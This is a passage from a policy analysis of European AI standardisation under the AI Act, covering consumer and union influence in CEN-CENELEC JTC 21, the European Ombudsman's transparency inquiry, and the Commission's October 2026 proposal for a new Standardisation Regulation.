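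In its February 2026 newsletter, the task group linked to a public summary of the survey but reported no decision on the Copenhagen proposals. It also reported that the quality management standard had failed its enquiry in January because too few countries voted in favour and they represented too small a share of the population. The enquiry produced 1,288 comments, and Working Group 2 scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March to settle the remaining disagreements. Only drafts that passed their enquiry could skip the Formal Vote, so the societal stakeholders would have a second chance to submit an Opinion on the quality management draft.

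They should not be credited with the defeat, because national members cast the votes and the newsletter does not give the members' reasons. Some members may have wanted stronger consumer protection, while others may have found the requirements unclear or too heavy.

Tracing any change in a draft to ANEC, ETUC or their allies is just as difficult. The project editor proposes a response to each comment, anyone who disagrees can ask the group to reconsider, and the experts settle the matter in a meeting. The risk management draft alone received more than 1,300 comments and then over 400 requests for reconsideration. A record of who asked for what would show whether the allies had succeeded, but the committee's working documents are confidential. CEN-CENELEC reports that the experts were dealing with ETUC's June 2025 comments, but neither it nor the newsletters name any resulting change. The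 clearest example is still the footnote that Saint-Aubin described to Galvagna in 2023.

The strongest possible example of ANEC's influence since then is the risk management draft, which JTC 21 finished in December 2025. It explicitly addresses the needs of vulnerable people and covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. ANEC has worked on vulnerability and held a webinar with Fisk on the subject that same month. ANEC may have had some influence on the draft, but the AI Act requires providers to consider vulnerable groups, so the drafters would have had to address the subject anyway.

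Another change to the same standard is better documented. In 2025, Working Group 2 removed an annex with a catalogue of risks from the draft to save time, and planned to return to it as a separate project in 2026. Such a catalogue could help a provider notice harms it would otherwise miss, so the delay may leave consumers somewhat worse off.

The newsletters show little movement on bias, the subject ANEC had used for years to explain why standards matter. In December 2025 the draft's scope still referred to bias "unwanted" by the provider and deployer. By February 2026 the newsletter described it as bias that these companies do not intend, in line with their specifications and "within the framework of the AI Act". This may only be a paraphrase. Under the later wording, a bank that unintentionally turned down more applicants from one district would find it harder to argue that the gap falls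 outside the standard, but its own specifications would still help decide whether it does.

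## The campaign to change the rules, 2025 to December 2026

ECOS does little in JTC 21, but it has worked to change the general rules on standardisation. In January 2025 it finished a joint report, *Greater civil society and SME inclusion in international standardisation*, with ANEC, ETUC, SBS, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, Ireland, Sweden and the European standards bodies CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. The report came out of the High-Level Forum on European Standardisation, which advises the Commission. BEUC did not contribute to it.

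The campaign concerned the international standards bodies, ISO and the IEC. In June 2023, 34.4% of CEN's standards came from ISO and 74.4% of CENELEC's came from the IEC. Two private agreements govern this exchange, and the inclusiveness rules in Regulation 1025/2012 do not cover them. ANEC has automatic access to CEN and CENELEC committees, but at ISO and the IEC a European consumer group has to apply to each committee separately, and the committee votes on whether to admit it. According to ISO's own figures, consumer interests make up less than 1% of the stakeholders in its technical bodies.

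CEN and CENELEC could support this report without much harm to themselves, since most of the criticism concerns ISO and the IEC, and one heading calls inclusiveness "a clear strength" of the European system. The report also contains the main defence of the national delegation principle. Anyone may join a national mirror committee, so in theory each country's position already takes in every interest. Organisations also nominate their own experts, and a standards body cannot make a consumer group send one. Both points are correct, but they only describe what the rules allow. ECOS and its partners warn that if few consumer or worker experts sit in the national committees, the concerns of consumers and workers may never reach ISO or the IEC.

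The High-Level Forum endorsed the report. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the Commission extended the Forum's mandate by three years in September 2025. The allies can therefore still press for the recommendations there.

### ECOS's proposals for a new Regulation

ECOS was much more critical of Europe's own system in July 2025, when it answered the Commission's call for evidence on revising Regulation 1025/2012. Aissani and Ruiz (2025) wrote in *European standards*, "Having access is not the same as having equal access." They complained of unbalanced working groups, having no weight in decisions, and national positions that leave out other interests.

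Their main proposal was to make the standards bodies responsible for results. The current Regulation requires these bodies to try to include societal stakeholders, a duty they can meet by inviting a consumer group that cannot afford to come. ECOS wanted standards organisations to show how they had involved a broad range of people in the drafting, and whether the working group had adequately addressed the concerns of the Annex III organisations. This would fill a gap for AI, since nobody outside JTC 21 can trace how a comment from ANEC or ETUC was handled.

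Article 6 of the Regulation already requires national bodies to make participation easier for small firms, and ECOS wanted the same help for societal stakeholders. It also called on member states to address the shortage of environmental and consumer representatives in national bodies. Under the proposals, national committees would have to document their members' interests and publish this information online.

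Aissani and Ruiz accepted that standards take too long. They suggested that the Commission prepare its requests earlier, set deadlines according to the needs of the law, and cut administrative steps, but they wanted to keep the drafting stage, the public enquiry and the Formal Vote. Three months later, CEN and CENELEC adopted the measures that let some AI drafts skip the Formal Vote.

ECOS was also cautious about common specifications. It would allow them if the standards bodies refused a request, missed the deadline or delivered a text that did not meet the law's requirements. Before using them, the Commission would have to settle who coordinates the drafting, how to consult stakeholders and who keeps the text up to date. These conditions are reasonable. A company faced with both a harmonised standard and a Commission text on the same subject may not know which to follow, and ECOS itself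 warned of fragmentation. But without a fallback, the standards bodies could hold up a law by failing to deliver a standard.

ECOS concentrated on procedure, whereas the January 2024 paper by ANEC and BEUC opened with a call to ban standards that define rights. ECOS's demands would be easier for the Commission to accept because they do not limit what a standard may cover, but they would also do less about the problem that ANEC has raised since 2021.

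### The complaint to the Ombudsman

On 16 July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, about how the Commission oversees the AI standards (case 1974/2025/MIK). The case dealt with many of ANEC and BEUC's concerns, but they were not complainants.

Corporate Europe Observatory had already asked the Commission directly, in May 2025, for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2. The Commission's digital department replied in August that it did not receive agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing who the experts worked for. The answer was narrow, as the Commission later told the Ombudsman that five officials in one unit of its AI Office had access to JTC 21's folders on the committee's online platform. Corporate Europe Observatory could have asked for a review of the August reply but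 did not.

It wanted the Commission to introduce rules similar to those for its own expert groups. The Commission would publish the experts' affiliations, and consultants would declare their interests and name their clients. The minutes and working documents would be public, and the Commission would do more to balance the interests in the committee.

Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025 and sent the Commission 13 questions. Her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, gives some support to ANEC's view of what is at stake. She wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to address "not only technical but also broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights. The JTC 21 experts who spoke to Galvagna in 2023 had said they avoid such choices.

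Anjinho also questioned the Commission's statement in January 2025 that it was not responsible for the content the standards bodies produce "or the way in which they produce it". This was hard to reconcile with the James Elliott judgment, which requires the Commission to monitor their work in detail. The Commission replied on 12 February 2026 that the quotation was incomplete, because it had also mentioned its power to accept or reject a finished standard. It now fully accepted that it must monitor the drafting and check the result, but it still left the technical content to the standards bodies.

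In this answer, the Commission said it would assess the AI standards with its own staff, from the AI Office and its Joint Research Centre. This meets only part of ANEC and BEUC's demand. They had wanted to replace the outside consultants who assess harmonised standards, but also to give the Annex III organisations a place in the assessment.

### Are drafts part of EU law?

The dispute over access to documents was about the scope of the Court of Justice's March 2024 judgment, which found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that the process of writing standards must therefore be open too, and that the public has a right to know who the experts work for. The Commission argued that the judgment does not cover drafts, minutes and agendas, which are not part of EU law because a standard has legal effect only after its reference appears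 in the Official Journal. It also said that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, and that it must refuse access in such cases unless there is an overriding public interest. It added that anyone can read and comment on a draft during the public enquiry.

The Commission is right that the judgment concerned finished standards. But in an April 2026 letter, published as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho pointed out that the Court had not ruled on documents from the drafting process and had left open whether there could be an overriding public interest in those too. She asked for a meeting by mid-June to discuss what legal means the Commission has to demand more openness.

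Timing also weakens the Commission's argument in practice. By the time a standard becomes law, the experts have made their compromises and most of the chances to object have passed. The quality management standard has already reached this point. A citizen can now rely on the judgment to ask for its text, but the minutes that might explain the text remain confidential. The public enquiry does not solve this, because it shows what a draft requires but not which companies' experts proposed each requirement.

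The Commission's defence of industry was more convincing. It said that the work needs highly technical people and that companies are the main users of the standards, so it is reasonable for them to take an active part. This is a good argument against strict quotas for each interest, but not against publishing experts' affiliations, which would not remove any engineers from the committee. In January 2025, the Commission had cited data protection and copyright as reasons not to share the minutes widely. However, JTC 21 could publish the number of experts from each company without naming the experts, at least for companies that send several.

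### The decision of November 2026

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the summary of her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, was reviewing the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to increase civil society's part in the process.

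She nevertheless stressed that procedures for measures with such an important role in EU law should be transparent. She encouraged the Commission to "use the means at its disposal" to get the standards bodies to open up their procedures, and suggested several ways to do so. The European Ombudsman's office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The title sounds stronger than the decision, since an Ombudsman's suggestions do not bind the Commission, and the Commission would itself only be encouraging CEN and CENELEC.

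Under the Commission's AI standardisation request, CEN and CENELEC must report every six months, including on how they have helped small firms and societal stakeholders to take part. The Commission could publish these reports, or ask for figures on which interests the experts represent.

ANEC and ETUC's work inside the committee probably helped the Commission's case. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission pointed to their roles there and to their EU grants. This is awkward for the allies because the more they take part, the easier it is for the Commission to show that the system is open, even if they cannot show that they have changed a draft.

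### The Commission's proposal of October 2026

By the time of the decision, the Commission had proposed a law that could go further than the Ombudsman's suggestions. On 6 October 2026 it presented its proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation, which would replace Regulation 1025/2012. One of its main aims is to develop standards faster. The Commission wants to cut the average time from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

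The table compares earlier demands with the proposal, as summarised in EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

| Subject | What the allies had asked for | October 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | ECOS: a duty to achieve results as well as make an effort | Stronger duties on European and national standards bodies to ensure effective participation |
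| Openness | ECOS: publish which interests sit on each committee | Transparency and accountability requirements |
| Access to standards | ANEC and BEUC: make harmonised standards free to read | Free access through dedicated repositories |
| Common specifications | ECOS: a fallback with clear criteria and an inclusive process | A "targeted fallback measure", with clearer rules on its use |
| Speed | ECOS: fixed deadlines, but no loss of the enquiry or Formal Vote | Clearer deadlines, interim documents, and work by other standards organisations |

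The clearest gain is free access to standards. The Commission would write the Court's recent rulings into the Regulation, so if a bank's AI system rejected someone's loan application, that person could read the standard the supplier followed. Otherwise, each reader might have to rely on the rulings to request a standard.

The duties on national bodies could matter more in the long run, because countries decide how to vote in those bodies. How much the duties help depends on how the final law defines effective participation. The proposal groups civil society with small firms, academia and public authorities. If a national body could meet its duty with a combined figure for these groups, like the one the Commission used for JTC 21, a committee with no consumer expert might comply. ANEC and its allies would be better off with a separate duty for each group, and with ECOS's idea that drafters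 must explain how they handled each group's concerns.

Other parts of the proposal could work against the allies. Interim documents would help companies show that they comply with the law before the full standard is finished, but companies may then build their systems around a text that consumer groups are still trying to change. The Commission would also let other standards organisations contribute to urgent or highly specialised work, and make greater use of outside technical specifications. ANEC has a right to a seat in CEN and CENELEC, but may have no such right in the other organisations. The proposal sets conditions and safeguards for using outside specifications, and ECOS would want these to include consumer and environmental participation.

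Parts of the technology sector like the plan. OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology, welcomed it the next day (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*).

The EUbusiness summary mentions no new funding for consumer groups or unions. Without money for more experts, an organisation as short of staff as ETUC would benefit less from a stronger right to participate. The summary also mentions no rule to keep fundamental rights out of harmonised standards, the measure that ANEC and BEUC had put first in 2024.

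### Small firms want something different

SBS had supported ECOS's report in January 2025, but it responded to the proposal with other business groups. On 3 December 2026 it published the *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* with SMEunited, which represents small and medium-sized firms, and the European Builders Confederation. The three organisations welcomed the Commission's objectives but called for stronger representation of small firms.

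Two days after the proposal came out, SMEunited had already warned that the new law could reduce small firms' role in standardisation to supporting EU legislation. This was its main worry, set out in a press release carried as EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026). Most standards have nothing to do with EU law, and a small builder or software company may care just as much about the standards that let its products work with those of larger firms. SMEunited wants standards to serve competitiveness as well as compliance.

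ECOS wants nearly the opposite. It wants the EU's yearly plan for standardisation to put the needs of legislation first and stay free from the influence of other interests. The societal stakeholders have good reason to concentrate on harmonised standards, because those carry legal weight and the groups have too few people to cover much else. If the final Regulation directs money and attention mainly to these standards, ECOS would get much of what it wants, and SMEunited's fear would be confirmed.

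Free access to standards and cheaper participation would still help both sides, because small firms also struggle to pay for standards and to send people to years of meetings. ECOS has asked for the help that small firms already get under Article 6. Granting this would take nothing from those firms unless national bodies had to fund both from the same budget. The two sides may still disagree about how much testing an AI standard should require, which a new Regulation would not settle.

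### How much time the Digital Omnibus leaves

Another law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable for the AI standards in 2026. The Council of the EU gave the law, which simplifies parts of the AI Act, final approval in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and it entered into force on 27 July (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). It postponed the duties for high-risk uses on the Act's own list, such as credit scoring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers by a year, to 2 August 2028.

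The extra 16 months weaken the case for the shortcuts that CEN and CENELEC adopted in October 2025, when they expected the duties to apply within a year. The working groups could use the time to deal with more of the enquiry comments before companies start to rely on the text.

Slow standards work could use up much of the extra time, though. The quality management standard took about a year from the start of its enquiry to citation in the Official Journal. That year included a failed enquiry and a Formal Vote, so other drafts may move faster. At the same pace, the risk management standard, which went to enquiry in May 2026, would be cited around May 2027, leaving companies about seven months to apply it before the first duties begin. If the enquiry on the bias standard opened in January 2027, citation would follow in January 2028, a month after a bank's credit-scoring system had to comply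 with the Act.

In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delays and could issue guidance to fill the gaps. It also said it would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards did not meet the Act's requirements. Guidance could reach companies sooner than a standard, but it would not give them a presumption of conformity.

The new Standardisation Regulation will probably come too late to help ANEC and its allies with these drafts. The European Parliament and the Council still have to examine it. The current Regulation began to apply in January 2013, 19 months after the Commission proposed it in June 2011. At that pace, the new one would apply from about May 2028, five months after the duties on credit scoring begin.
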